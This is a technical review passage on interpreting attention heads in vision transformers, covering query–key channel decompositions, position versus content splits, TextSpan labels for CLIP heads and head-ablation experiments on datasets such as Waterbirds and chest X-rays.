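Each piece is a channel of strength $\sigma_n$ that links one query feature, the direction $u_n$, to one key feature, the direction $v_n$. The channel raises the score when the query token has a large component along $u_n$ and the key token has one along $v_n$. Queries and keys in ViT-B/16 have 64 numbers each, so a head has at most 64 channels. Each toy head has one channel, and in the content–position head, $u$ is "bird" and $v$ is "left".

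Channels are better units than the individual entries of the query and key vectors. Those entries have no fixed meaning, because stretching all the query vectors and shrinking the keys to match would change them without changing any score. The same rescaling would leave $M$ and its channels unchanged.

The channels are unique only if their strengths differ. Suppose a toy head matches on position and content equally strongly, so that $M$ has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. One position channel and one content channel reproduce every score, but so do two channels that each mix position and content. Trained heads rarely have exactly equal strengths, but when two strengths are close, a small change in the weights can turn pure channels into mixed ones.

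Pan and colleagues' decomposition also omits the constant that many models add to their queries, because the constant doesn't depend on the input. But it is multiplied by each key, so it can raise one token's attention score for every query. If every token in a head attends to the same patch, this term may be part of the reason.

### Similar tokens early, dissimilar tokens late

Before decomposing any matrices, Pan and colleagues tested what patches attend to in 16 models. These included supervised, CLIP, DINO and SimMIM models, as well as DeiT, which learns partly by imitating another network, and I-JEPA, which predicts the representations of hidden regions instead of their pixels. They used 2,001 pictures from the Odd-One-Out dataset, each showing a group of similar objects and one that differs. In each picture, they chose a patch on the odd object and a patch on one of the others, and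 measured how much of each patch's attention fell on the same kind of object, the other kind and the background.

In most models, the early layers attended mainly to the same kind of object, and deeper layers gradually shifted towards the background and the other kind of object. Pan and colleagues call the early behaviour grouping and the late behaviour contextualisation. However, distance alone could explain the early result. Neighbouring patches usually belong to the same object, and early layers contain many local and offset heads, which would do well on this test without comparing what the patches show.

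As a second test, Pan and colleagues took the cosine of the angle between $u_n$ and $v_n$ for each channel and averaged it over a head's channels, weighted by their strengths. The cosine is 1 when the two directions are the same, and the channel then makes tokens attend to tokens like themselves. It is 0 when they are perpendicular, and the channel links two unrelated features. It is −1 when they are opposite, and the channel links opposites. The average was high in early layers and fell with depth, reaching 0 in the middle layers of some models.

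It rose again in the last few layers of the DINO, DeiT, pretrained SimMIM and Huge models. Pan and colleagues suggest that the last layers depend most on the training objective. Reconstructing hidden patches may require consistency between tokens, while classification requires collecting different kinds of information. The SimMIM results support this, because the late rise disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the model on class labels. Other models fit the explanation less well. The I-JEPA encoder was trained without labels but showed no late rise, and the explanation doesn't cover the rise in the Huge models.

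A high cosine is also partly an artefact, because token vectors in these models tend to point in similar directions even when they come from different images. Subtracting this background similarity preserved the trend with depth but made the heads look less biased towards similar tokens.

Pan and colleagues then looked at the eight ImageNet photographs, out of 50,000, that activated each channel most strongly. In early layers, channels usually responded to colour or texture, and sometimes to position. In later layers of a DINO model, one channel linked an animal's face to its eyes, nose and mouth. Another linked the lower part of a car to the upper part and the wheels, and a third linked a fish, or something else held in a hand, to the person holding it. These examples are suggestive, but they may not show what a channel does in ordinary photographs.

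They checked this more broadly on ADE20K, a collection of scene images with outlined objects. For each channel, they tested whether the query and key directions picked out the same object in the five images that activated that channel most. The directions agreed more often in early layers than in late ones, though models varied considerably.

None of these measurements separates position from content. A channel that matches a position with itself gets the same cosine of 1 as a channel that matches red with red. Because neighbouring patches have similar position embeddings, an early head that "groups similar tokens" could be grouping them by position.

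### Splitting each token into position and content

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) addresses this by splitting the tokens before it analyses the channels. The method adapts earlier work on language models. At each layer, it writes the token at position $j$ in a given picture as

$$x_j = \mu + p_j + c_j$$

The layer mean $\mu$ is the average token over all pictures and positions. The position part $p_j$ is the average token at position $j$ over all pictures, minus $\mu$. The content part $c_j$ is the remainder, which is the difference between this picture's token at position $j$ and the average token there.

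The researchers applied this to every layer of a supervised ViT-B/16 and a DINOv2-B/14 with registers, each with 12 layers of 12 heads, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs. To check the split, they trained linear classifiers to identify a patch's position from its vector. The classifiers were nearly perfect on whole tokens in early layers but no better than chance on the content part. The chance-level result is limited evidence that the split works, because subtracting the average at each position removes what a linear classifier would mainly use.

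A position part can also contain content. *Objects as Addresses*, which averages keys by position in a similar way, notes that things that often appear in one part of the picture affect the average there. Suppose the left column of the toy pictures shows a bird three times out of four and the right column one time out of four. The content number then averages 0.5 on the left and −0.5 on the right, and the split assigns these averages to position. On a large sample, position would account for a quarter of the content number's average square. The method would then describe the content–content head's match as 56% content–content, 38% content–position and 6% position–position, even though the head never uses position. Some of this mixing is likely in real photographs, which often have sky at the top and the main subject in the middle.

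With three parts on each side, the match has nine pairings. The method measures the energy of each pairing in each channel, which is the sum of the squared contributions to the scores:

$$E_n(a,b) = \sigma_n^2\,\sum_i (a_i\cdot u_n)^2\,\sum_j (b_j\cdot v_n)^2$$

Here $a$ is the query token's layer mean, position part or content part, and $b$ is any one of the same three for the key token. Unlike Pan's weighted average, this measure depends on whether real tokens use a channel, since a strong channel has no energy if no token has a component along its directions. The researchers then average mirrored pairings, such as position–content and content–position, which leaves six pairings.

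### Three classes of head in two models

In both models, content–content and content–position together held most of the energy in the query–key match, especially in deeper layers, and content–content was the larger of the two. The researchers conclude that attention in these layers depends mainly on what the patches show.

They also sort heads into three classes, named after the pairings in the toy example, and report that the classes appear in both models. To show how specialised the channels are, they place all 9,216 channels of each model in a triangle whose corners stand for the layer mean, position and content. Many lie near a corner, so they mostly use one kind of information.

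The evidence is better for pure channels than for pure heads. The paper gives neither a threshold for belonging to a class nor the number of heads in each, and according to its appendix, the fine-grained specialisation appears in channels rather than whole heads. A head with 32 position channels and 32 content channels would have much the same overall profile as one with 64 mixed channels. So the class names describe regions of a continuum, and two researchers could reasonably classify the same head differently.

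Averaging the content–position and position–content pairings also merges heads that work in opposite directions under the single label "content–position". A head in which bird patches attend to the left side of the picture selects its targets by position, while a head in which patches on the left side attend to birds selects them by content.

The two models differed in several ways:

| Measure | Supervised ViT-B/16 | DINOv2-B/14 |
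|---|---|---|
| Content–position energy | Lower in every layer | Higher in every layer |
| Spread of energy over channels | Concentrated in a few strong ones | Spread over many |
| Position parts by layer 5 | Almost on a single line | Still a two-dimensional sheet |

The last row describes the position parts reduced to three dimensions. In DINOv2, patches that neighbour each other in the image stayed neighbours in this space at every depth, while in the supervised model they crowded along one axis. The researchers think the preserved layout helps DINOv2 recognise whole shapes. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by disturbing the layout and measuring shape recognition.

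The models also differ in training data, patch size and registers, and with one model of each kind we can't tell which difference matters. Channels of similar strength are the least well determined, and DINOv2 spreads its energy over many of them. Some of its individual channels may be less meaningful than the supervised model's, even though the researchers found its channels slightly purer.

### Parts of the score that cancel

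Energy is calculated from scores before the softmax, but adding the same amount to all of a query's scores doesn't change the softmax output. For example, if a query's scores for two keys are 0 and 1, the weights are 0.27 and 0.73. If the scores are 10 and 11, the weights are the same, but the sum of squared scores rises from 1 to 221.

This affects every pairing in which the key side is the layer mean, since the mean is the same for all keys. It also affects part of the content. In a dark photograph, for example, the content part of every key token includes the same darkness, which adds the same amount to all of a query's scores. Position parts don't have this problem because they average to zero over the picture. The energy measure therefore probably overstates content compared with position, though nobody has measured by how much.

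Position can also matter when its share of the energy is small. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* tested this in three classifiers by swapping the few features that carry most of the position information. Swapping them between patches of the same image, which scrambles position, reduced accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points more than swapping them between patches at the same position in two images, which preserves position. The swap affects everything later in the network, so we don't know how much of the loss comes from attention.

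### A head that selects by place

Editing the query–key match can show what its parts do, whereas energy shows only how large they are. *Objects as Addresses* edited the match mainly for one DINOv2 head, in layer 10 of 12. The researchers chose this head because it was good at distinguishing individuals of the same category, such as two zebras in one picture. Their test compared pairs of patches on one individual with pairs spanning two individuals at the same offset, so neither distance nor category could distinguish the two kinds of pair.

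They averaged the head's keys at each position over many pictures and fitted linear and quadratic functions of row and column to the averages. The linear function explained 67% of the variation between positions and the quadratic one explained 91%. With a linear function, a query's match scores can only increase toward one side of the picture, whereas a quadratic function can create a peak anywhere, for example on a particular zebra.

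Combining a patch's query with this function gives the place where the head would attend if its keys contained only position. Across 215 scenes, this predicted place tracked where the patch's attention landed on average. The prediction was imperfect because the real keys also contain content.

The researchers then pasted identical copies of a zebra onto one background. The patches of each copy attended to a different region, and when one copy moved, its region moved with it while the other copy's hardly changed. If the head had matched on appearance alone, both copies would have attended to the same places. Editing the position-seeking component of the queries redirected attention towards another individual, in this head and in the selected heads of most other models they tested. These experiments give much stronger evidence than an energy score does that some heads select their targets by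 position, although the heads tested were chosen for telling individuals apart.

The head doesn't fit neatly into the three classes. Its keys depend largely on position, but its queries must combine position with content, because different parts of one animal attend to the same region.

### Colour, brightness and neighbour heads

"Content" covers everything that varies between pictures, including colour, texture and the kind of object. Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AttentionViz*, looked for more specific matches by projecting a head's query and key vectors from many patches onto the same plane, so that a query usually lands near the keys it matches well.

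The method shifts all keys by the same vector to give them the same centre as the queries, which doesn't change the attention weights after the softmax. It can also multiply all queries by a number and divide all keys by the same number, which brings vectors of very different lengths to a similar scale. After these adjustments, but before the projection, query–key pairs with larger scores tended to be closer together, with rank correlations between score and distance of −0.87 for ViT-B/32 and −0.88 for ViT-B/16 on COCO photographs.

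To look for colour heads, Yeh and colleagues gave ViT-B/32 artificial pictures with smooth gradients of colour or brightness in every direction, so position couldn't explain how a head grouped the patches. One head grouped colourful patches by hue and another grouped grey patches by brightness, wherever the patches lay. With wave patterns, a further head arranged patches by the spacing and angle of the stripes. The experiment shows that the heads can match on colour, but they might match on something else in photographs, where colour varies together with texture and objects.

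Colouring the points by row and column revealed heads that match patches by position. Four heads in layers 1 and 2 (the second and third layers, since the study counts from 0) grouped each patch with its neighbour to the left, right, top or bottom. In layers 3 and 4, similar heads grouped patches with their whole row or column. Both kinds resemble the offset and axial heads that other researchers found from attention maps. This agreement is reassuring because the plots use the queries and keys themselves rather than attention maps.

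One head in the first layer attended only to the query patch, so it moved no information between patches. Its query and key matrices had a correlation of 0.94, so each token's query resembled its own key. This head is a narrower version of the heads in language models that attend to other copies of the same word.

The plots are better for suggesting classes than for establishing them. They show only 10 pictures per head for ViT-B/32 and four for ViT-B/16. Reducing 64 dimensions to two or three also distorts distances. One researcher interviewed by Yeh and colleagues asked how to know whether to trust the shapes.

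Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, test for a specific match in a more controlled way. They compare a query with two keys that differ only in one chosen property, which matches the query in one key but not in the other. Over many such examples, they average the products of query and key entries separately for the matching and non-matching keys, then subtract one average from the other. The difference isolates the directions through which that property affects the score.

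The method was tested on small artificial heads and then on two language models. In vision, the two keys could come from patches of the same colour in different places, or of different colours in the same place. The method failed to recover the separate properties when they needed more dimensions than the head had, because the head packed them into shared directions. A vision head with 64 dimensions may do the same, in which case it could not be divided cleanly into position, colour and object channels.

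### Models that rotate queries and keys

The split into layer mean, position and content suits models that add a position embedding to each patch, as the supervised ViT and DINOv2 do. Many newer encoders, including DINOv3, use rotary encoding instead. The score before scaling is then

$$x_i^\top\, W_Q^\top R_i^\top R_j W_K\, x_j$$

where $R_i$ is the rotation for the row and column of patch $i$. The product $R_i^\top R_j$ depends only on the offset between the two patches. The head therefore has a different query–key matrix for each offset, up to 729 of them on a 14×14 grid, and no single set of channels describes it.

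A head in such a model can match on relative position even if the tokens contain no position information. Averaging tokens by position would miss this and attribute the match to content.

The tokens do acquire some position information as they pass through the layers. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* found almost none at the input of four rotary models, but by the fifth layer a linear classifier could identify the row or column of patches at the edge of the image with 95–100% accuracy, compared with 14–56% for interior patches. The split would therefore show a position part in later layers, strongest near the edges, but would still miss what the rotations contribute in every layer.

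## Classifying heads by what they write: text labels for CLIP heads

The query–key match explains why a head attends to a patch, but not what the head copies from it. The head's output is a vector of several hundred numbers, and in most vision transformers nothing links those numbers to words. CLIP is an exception, because its training places images and captions in one shared vector space. To classify a photograph, a user turns each class name into a phrase such as "An image of a Chihuahua" and picks the phrase whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model isn't trained on those classes. Gandelsman and colleagues use the same space to describe individual heads.

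### Splitting the image vector into head outputs

CLIP computes an image's vector $z$ by multiplying the final class token by a learned matrix $P$. That final token is the starting class token plus everything the layers added to it, so

$$z = P x^{(0)} + \sum_{l}\sum_{k} P\,h^{(l,k)} + \sum_{l} P\,m^{(l)}$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the starting class token and $h^{(l,k)}$ is the output of head $k$ in layer $l$ at the class token. The last term, $m^{(l)}$, is the output of the layer's MLP, the small network that processes each token separately. Each head output is also a sum over tokens:

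$$P\,h^{(l,k)} = \sum_j c_j^{(l,k)} \qquad c_j^{(l,k)} = A_{\mathrm{cls},j}\,P\,W_O W_V\,x_j$$

The weight $A_{\mathrm{cls},j}$ is the attention that the class token gives to token $j$ in this head. Every $c_j^{(l,k)}$ lies in the shared space, so it can be compared with the vector $t$ of any phrase. Because the dot product is linear, $t \cdot z$ splits into one number per head and token. A ViT-L/14 has 24 layers of 16 heads and uses 257 tokens for a 224-pixel image, which gives 98,688 such numbers.

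Adding the terms over all tokens gives the contribution of one head, and adding them over all heads gives the contribution of one patch. Gandelsman and colleagues mapped the patch contributions for the phrase naming each object and used the maps to outline objects in ImageNet photographs. The maps classified 75.2% of pixels correctly as object or background, against 70.3% for the best of six other methods. The terms therefore carry information about which part of the image supports a phrase.

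The formula leaves out the normalization before $P$, where the model subtracts the mean of the token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Gandelsman and colleagues record both values when they run the model and treat them as constants. The terms then add up exactly, but they don't exactly predict the effect of removing a head, because that would also change the standard deviation.

### Which terms matter

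Gandelsman and colleagues measured the terms in three OpenCLIP models, open versions of CLIP trained on about two billion captioned images. They replaced the direct contributions of all MLPs with their averages over ImageNet. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 70.2% to 67.0% in ViT-B/16, from 75.3% to 74.1% in ViT-L/14 and from 78.0% to 76.3% in ViT-H/14. Replacing the direct contributions of every attention layer except the last four in the same way also changed accuracy little, but replacing those of the last four as well reduced it drastically.

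These tests measure only direct contributions, so the model may still depend heavily on its MLPs and early heads, where the method has little to label. In ViT-L/14, the method labels the 64 heads in the last four layers and leaves the other 320 unlabeled.

### TextSpan

The labels come from an algorithm called TextSpan. It starts with one head's contributions $c_1, c_2, \dots$ for many images and a pool of candidate descriptions, each with its own vector $t_j$. Gandelsman and colleagues used 3,498 short descriptions written by ChatGPT. After projecting the description vectors onto the space that the head's outputs span, the algorithm repeats three steps:

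1. Take the dot product of each description with the head's output for every image.
2. Choose the description whose dot products vary most across images.
3. Remove the chosen direction from all the outputs and all the descriptions.

For a chosen description $t$, the third step replaces each output $c_n$ with

$$c_n - \frac{c_n \cdot t}{\lVert t\rVert^2}\,t$$

and does the same to each remaining description vector.

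Suppose the shared space has only two dimensions and the head has processed four pictures of balls. The head outputs (3, 1) for a striped red ball, (3, −1) for a plain red ball, (−3, 1) for a striped grey ball and (−3, −1) for a plain grey ball. The pool contains three descriptions, whose vectors are invented.

| Description | Vector | Variance in round 1 | Vector after round 1 | Variance in round 2 |
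|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 9 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Scarlet | (0.96, 0.28) | 8.4 | (0, 0.28) | 0.08 |
| Striped | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |

The dot products of "red" with the four outputs are 3, 3, −3 and −3, which have a variance of 9, so TextSpan picks "red" first. Removing that direction leaves the outputs (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1). "Scarlet" had nearly as high a variance as "red" in the first round, but "red" already explains almost all the variance that "scarlet" would, so TextSpan picks "striped" second. The two picks explain 90% and 10% of the variance.

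Reversing a vector doesn't change the variance along it, so a description with the vector (−1, 0) would have tied with "red" in the first round, although the head's output points away from it whenever the ball is red. A description in the list therefore names an axis along which the output varies, and the images that activate the head most may show the opposite of the description.

### What the labels look like

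The researchers read each head's top descriptions and named their common theme, if they had one. The table gives shortened versions of the top three descriptions for six heads of ViT-L/14, with layers numbered from 0 to 23.

| Layer and head | Label | Top descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 22, 1 | Shapes | Semicircular arch, isosceles triangle, oval |
| 22, 11 | Colours | Charcoal grey, sepia, white backdrop |
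| 23, 10 | Counting | Six subjects, four people, the number 3 |
| 22, 8 | Letters | The letters V, F and D |
| 21, 11 | Geo-locations | Photos from Arizona, Alberta and Rio de Janeiro |
| 21, 4 | None | Dogs, a bridge, the letter R |

Researchers can check a head's label by looking at its patch terms. In one location head, the patches of a Paris picture that contributed to "Photo taken in Paris, France" were those showing the Eiffel Tower.

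Gandelsman and colleagues also tested how much of the model's behaviour the descriptions capture. They replaced each late head's output with its projection onto the head's 60 chosen descriptions and replaced everything else with averages. ViT-L/14 still reached 72.8% on ImageNet, against 75.3% for the intact model. This is weak evidence that the descriptions are meaningful, because each head works with 64 numbers. Its output can therefore vary in only about 64 directions, and 60 independent descriptions cover nearly all of them whatever the words mean. Better evidence is that ChatGPT's descriptions outperformed both random vectors and common English words at every set size from 10 to 60.

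Many heads resemble the last one in the table. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such a head may have no coherent role, that the pool may lack the right descriptions, or that several heads may have a role only together. The pool also affects the results for heads that seem to have a clear role. After a first round, the researchers asked ChatGPT for more examples of the patterns they had found, including colours and letters. The top five descriptions for a head that responds to colour can then all be colours, while a theme missing from the pool can't appear.

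A tidy list of descriptions may also cover only a small part of what a head writes. In *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) show that TextSpan is nearly the same as simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, a signal-processing algorithm. They also chose descriptions for each head's first principal component alone, the direction in which its output varies most. These were extremely similar to TextSpan's descriptions for the letters head but differed substantially for some other heads. In late layers, the first component accounts for only about 10% of a head's variance on average. A head could therefore look like a pure letter head because its first component is about letters, even though most of its variance lies in other directions.

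### Removing the background from Waterbirds

Waterbirds is a test set of water birds and land birds pasted onto photographs of water or land. Models often rely on the background, so they misclassify birds whose background doesn't match their type. Gandelsman and colleagues chose the heads whose descriptions were about locations and replaced those heads' direct contributions with averages, without any training. The table shows the result for ViT-L/14.

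| Bird and background | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Water bird on water | 93.1% | 92.1% |
| Water bird on land | 66.2% | 77.8% |
| Land bird on water | 47.7% | 72.9% |
| Land bird on land | 94.8% | 94.9% |

In ViT-L/14, accuracy for the worst of the four groups rose from 48% to 73%. It rose less in the other two models, from 45.6% to 57.5% in ViT-B/16 and from 37.2% to 43.3% in ViT-H/14. As a baseline, the researchers removed ten random heads five times and kept the best result, which was 57.7% for ViT-L/14. That is a gain of about ten points, so chance alone doesn't explain the 25-point gain.

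In ViT-H/14, accuracy for water birds on water fell from 69.8% to 62.3%. This also fits the labels, because water was a helpful cue for those pictures. The experiment is good evidence that the location heads carry information about the background, since the researchers chose them from their descriptions rather than by testing them on Waterbirds. The experiment doesn't test the labels for shapes, colours or letters.

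### How clean the labels are

Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, applied TextSpan to the last four layers of six CLIP models. They labelled five heads by hand and had ChatGPT label the rest from those examples. Their entanglement score measures how often heads share a label, on average, so it is zero if every head has its own. Their association score is the share of heads whose label fits at least three of their top five descriptions, as judged by hand.

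*Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) repeated the exercise on the same six models, but used three language models to judge whether each description fits. A description counted only if all three agreed. The last two columns come from this study.

| Model | Entanglement | At least 3 of 5 fit, judged by hand | At least 3 of 5 fit, judged by language models | All 5 fit, judged by language models |
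|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 0.44 | 44% | 75% | 17% |
| ViT-B/32, OpenCLIP | 0.52 | 15% | 63% | 23% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 0.50 | 35% | 79% | 21% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenCLIP | 0.54 | 17% | 77% | 27% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 0.36 | 45% | 66% | 25% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenCLIP | 0.34 | 56% | 84% | 33% |

Both studies conclude that larger models have cleaner heads. The entanglement scores support this, and so does the last column if we compare models from the same developer. But even in the best model, only a third of the late heads have five descriptions that all fit their label.

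The two middle columns use the same criterion for the same models, but their values differ widely. For the OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the share is 17% in one study and 77% in the other, even though the second study required three judges to agree. Broad labels may be part of the reason. Four of the 13 fully consistent heads in that model are labelled "Descriptions" or "Descriptive", which would fit almost any phrase in the pool. The result can therefore depend as much on the label and the judge as on the head. The entanglement score has the same problem, because broad labels such as "Objects" make more heads share a label.

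*Pruning the Paradox* also tested the labels by setting heads' attention weights to zero. Removing the location heads from OpenAI's ViT-B/16 cut its accuracy at naming the country in a photograph from 22.8% to 14.1%, while removing heads with unrelated labels had little effect. Among this model's fully consistent heads, the paper lists one labelled "Locations" and two labelled "Settings", so the drop probably came from very few heads.

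Removing the fully consistent heads usually hurt accuracy more than removing the same number of other heads chosen at random. In the OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, however, removing the 13 most consistent heads lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.8% to 78.9%, while removing the six least consistent ones lowered it to 75.4%. Heads can evidently matter a lot to a model even when their descriptions don't fit together.

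### Labels from the weights

TextSpan's labels depend on the images it is run on. If a head responds to something rare in those images, its output will vary little along the corresponding direction, and the head won't get the matching label. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) avoids this by labelling the weights. It applies the singular value decomposition to a head's matrix $W_O W_V$, which gives up to 64 pairs of directions in ViT-L/14. In each pair, one direction describes the input the head responds to and the other describes what it writes in response. The method then approximates the written direction by a combination of a few phrases from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday concepts.

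Three of their published examples come from heads that Gandelsman and colleagues had labelled in the same model:

| Layer and head | Phrases from the weights | Descriptions from TextSpan |
|---|---|---|
| 22, 7 | Late December, winterwear | Winter wonderland, spring blooms, autumn leaves |
| 20, 4 | Two girls, comedy duos | A pair of subjects, five subjects, a trio of friends |
| 21, 11 | Ocean beach, surf culture, San Diego | Photos from Arizona, Alberta and Rio de Janeiro |

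The agreement is encouraging because one method uses images and the other doesn't. However, Gentile and colleagues chose the examples. Both methods also rely on CLIP's text encoder, so they could share its mistakes. The weights show only what a head can write, and a direction with a clear meaning may rarely be active.

This method can remove part of a head. On Waterbirds, zeroing the directions related to backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 70.6%, compared with 68.0% for zeroing whole heads chosen with TextSpan. Removing the same number of random directions lowered worst-group accuracy to 45.1% on average. The 2.6-point advantage over zeroing whole heads is small, but it is consistent with some heads mixing background information with something useful.

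### Numbers, letters and script

Basile and colleagues checked some labels on other kinds of images by comparing each head's main directions of variation on ImageNet with those on 13 other datasets. The "counting" head stood out on both MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Its descriptions mix numbers of people with written numerals, so "numbers" is probably a better label than "counting".

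The label "letters" has a similar problem. CLIP sometimes classifies a picture by a word written in it, so it may label a cat as a goose if the word "goose" appears next to it. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads responsible in five OpenCLIP models, without using descriptions or class labels. For each late head, they learned a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active for any image. They then added text along one edge of each picture and measured how strongly the patches with text supported each feature. They called the heads whose features depended most on those patches "lexical" heads.

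To test the choice of heads, they moved all of the class token's attention in them from the patches to the class token itself. Average accuracy on photographs of everyday objects with misleading sticky notes rose from 45.6% to 75.8%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by only 0.4 points, to 81.1%. This is strong evidence that the selected heads pass written words on to the output.

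However, these heads appear to detect the form of script, readable or not, so they may not respond to words or letters as such. When Liu and colleagues replaced the text with scrambled characters, the ranking of heads barely changed in ViT-B/16 (rank correlation 0.98) and remained similar in ViT-H/14 (0.79). In ViT-B/16, even a blank or solid-coloured border gave a ranking that predicted fairly well which heads mattered, so some of that model's "lexical" heads may respond to borders in general. A pool of phrases about letters can't distinguish these possibilities, because it contains no description of unreadable script or of a border.

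### Models without a text encoder

DINO and supervised models have no text encoder, so their head outputs don't lie in a space shared with phrases. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, translate them into CLIP's space. Their method first splits a model's final vector into contributions $c_i$ from heads and MLPs, as Gandelsman and colleagues do for CLIP. It then learns a separate linear map $f_i$ for each contribution by minimising

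$$\mathbb{E}\Big[1-\cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\, z_{\mathrm{CLIP}}\Big)\Big] + \lambda\sum_i \lVert f_i^\top f_i - I\rVert_F$$

The first part makes the translated contributions add up to approximately CLIP's vector for the same image. The second part keeps each map close to a rotation, because otherwise a map could enlarge a minor feature of a head until it looked like the head's main role. Training the maps requires images but no labels.

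The translation can be checked on DeiT, a supervised model whose classifier has a vector for each ImageNet class. The researchers used TextSpan to find the ten classes that best describe each component, once in DeiT's own space and once after translation. On average, 18.5% of the ten classes matched exactly. With a single shared map, 8% matched, and two random lists of ten from 1,000 classes would share about 1%. Some of the classes that didn't match exactly were close, but most translated labels differed from the originals.

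The researchers also found that one component may encode several features and several components may share one, so they score every pair of component and feature instead of giving each head a label. For "pattern", they take the space spanned by phrases such as "striped pattern" and "spotted pattern", project both the component's contribution and the model's whole vector onto it, and correlate the two over ImageNet. A head can then score highly for both colour and texture, and ten heads can score highly for location.

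They used these scores to choose ten components per model that encode location but not birds, and replaced them with their averages on a cleaned version of Waterbirds.

| Model | Worst group before | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.7% | 74.4% |
| DeiT | 73.3% | 81.5% |
| DINO | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| DINOv2 | 96.7% | 97.8% |
| Swin | 83.4% | 87.1% |
| MaxViT | 77.7% | 81.4% |

Swin and MaxViT restrict attention to parts of the image in most or all of their layers. All six models improved, so the scores can be used to find components that carry background information even when labels for individual heads are unreliable. The paper reports no random baseline for this test, which matters because the best random removal in Gandelsman's experiment gained ten points.

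The choice of late layers also transfers less well to other models. In CLIP and DINOv2, replacing the last few layers with averages quickly reduced ImageNet accuracy to zero. In the four models trained on ImageNet, accuracy reached zero only after more than half the layers were replaced, and MaxViT's accuracy hardly changed when its last four were replaced. The ImageNet-trained models seem to encode the same useful features in many layers, so a label for one late head describes a smaller part of how they work.

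## Removing heads to test the classifications

If a head is correctly labeled a "location head", removing it should make the model worse at tasks that need locations and leave it about as good at the rest. Results for CLIP's location heads fit this prediction reasonably well when Gandelsman and colleagues removed them to reduce background information on Waterbirds. Many other labels are based only on attention maps, and a head can attend to something that has no effect on the model's output.

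### A head that attends to text on X-rays

Hospitals often print text in the corner of a chest X-ray, so a classifier could learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked for heads that might do this. They measured the class token's attention on 200 X-rays in a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ordinary photographs. One head in layer 8 put 34.6% of its weight on a single patch of printed text in one image. No other head put more than 12.4% on any patch.

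They counted the head as attending to the corner if the nine top-left patches received, on average, more than twice as much attention as a patch in the centre. This was true of 123 of the 200 images. In those images the nine patches together received about 15% of the attention, compared with 4.6% if it were spread evenly, so 34.6% on one patch is an extreme case.

The researchers then painted over the corner with texture from the surrounding area. The head's attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in the 123 images and stayed the same in the other 77. This is good evidence that something in the corner, most likely the text, draws the head's attention.

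Removing the head did not specifically affect the images in which it attends to the corner. In a model fine-tuned to diagnose chest X-rays, setting the head's output to zero changed the prediction for 4.9% of these images and 5.2% of the others (p = 0.340). Also zeroing two more heads raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7% (p = 0.532).

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the model also encodes the text in other components. That is possible, but the diagnosis may not depend on the text at all. Painting over the corner showed what attracts the head's attention, but not whether the classifier uses the head's output. There is also little evidence that the two extra heads read the text. The researchers chose them for their concentrated attention, and neither put more than about 9% of its attention on any one patch. Checking whether removing the text from the image changes the diagnosis would help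 decide between the explanations.

### Why removing one head at a time misleads

A small effect from removing a head is hard to interpret because other heads may do the same job. Later layers can also compensate for the missing output, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review mostly about language models. They add that a common way of judging explanations ignores both problems by assuming that components are independent.

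Li and colleagues asked deep-learning researchers to try their tool for exploring heads, which removed one head at a time. One researcher at first thought that only three heads mattered for a certain photograph, but this impression was misleading because the tool ignored dependencies between heads.

Suppose a model has four heads, A, B, C and D. A and B do the same job, so removing both lowers accuracy by 20 points, but removing only one of them has no effect. Removing C always lowers accuracy by 10 points, and removing D never changes it. For each head, the table compares the accuracy lost by removing it alone with the average loss from removing each pair that includes it.

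| Head | Loss when removed alone | Average loss over its three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 10 |
| D | 0 | 3.3 |

Removing one head at a time makes A and B look as useless as D. Removing heads in pairs shows that A and B matter, although D also scores above zero because one of its pairs includes C.

*Beyond Head Importance* applies the same idea to large models. In each of $N$ trials, the researchers remove a random set of heads $S_n$ and record the drop in accuracy $D(S_n)$. The importance of head $h$ is its average drop over the $N_h$ trials that include it:

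$$I(h) = \frac{1}{N_h}\sum_{n\,:\,h\in S_n} D(S_n)$$

Each head's score is summed only over the trials in which that head was removed. The score also includes damage from removing other heads in the same trials, but this averages out over many trials, and the differences between scores become informative.

Random joint ablation still underestimates the importance of heads with many substitutes, and the underestimate grows with the number of substitutes. If each trial removes a quarter of the heads, a head with one duplicate is tested without it in about a quarter of its trials. A head in a group of six interchangeable heads is tested without the other five in roughly one trial in a thousand.

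### Importance in four video transformers

The researchers applied this method to four video transformers, each with 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 in total. V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 learned to predict representations of hidden parts of a video, while VideoMAE and VideoMAE V2 learned to reconstruct the hidden parts themselves.

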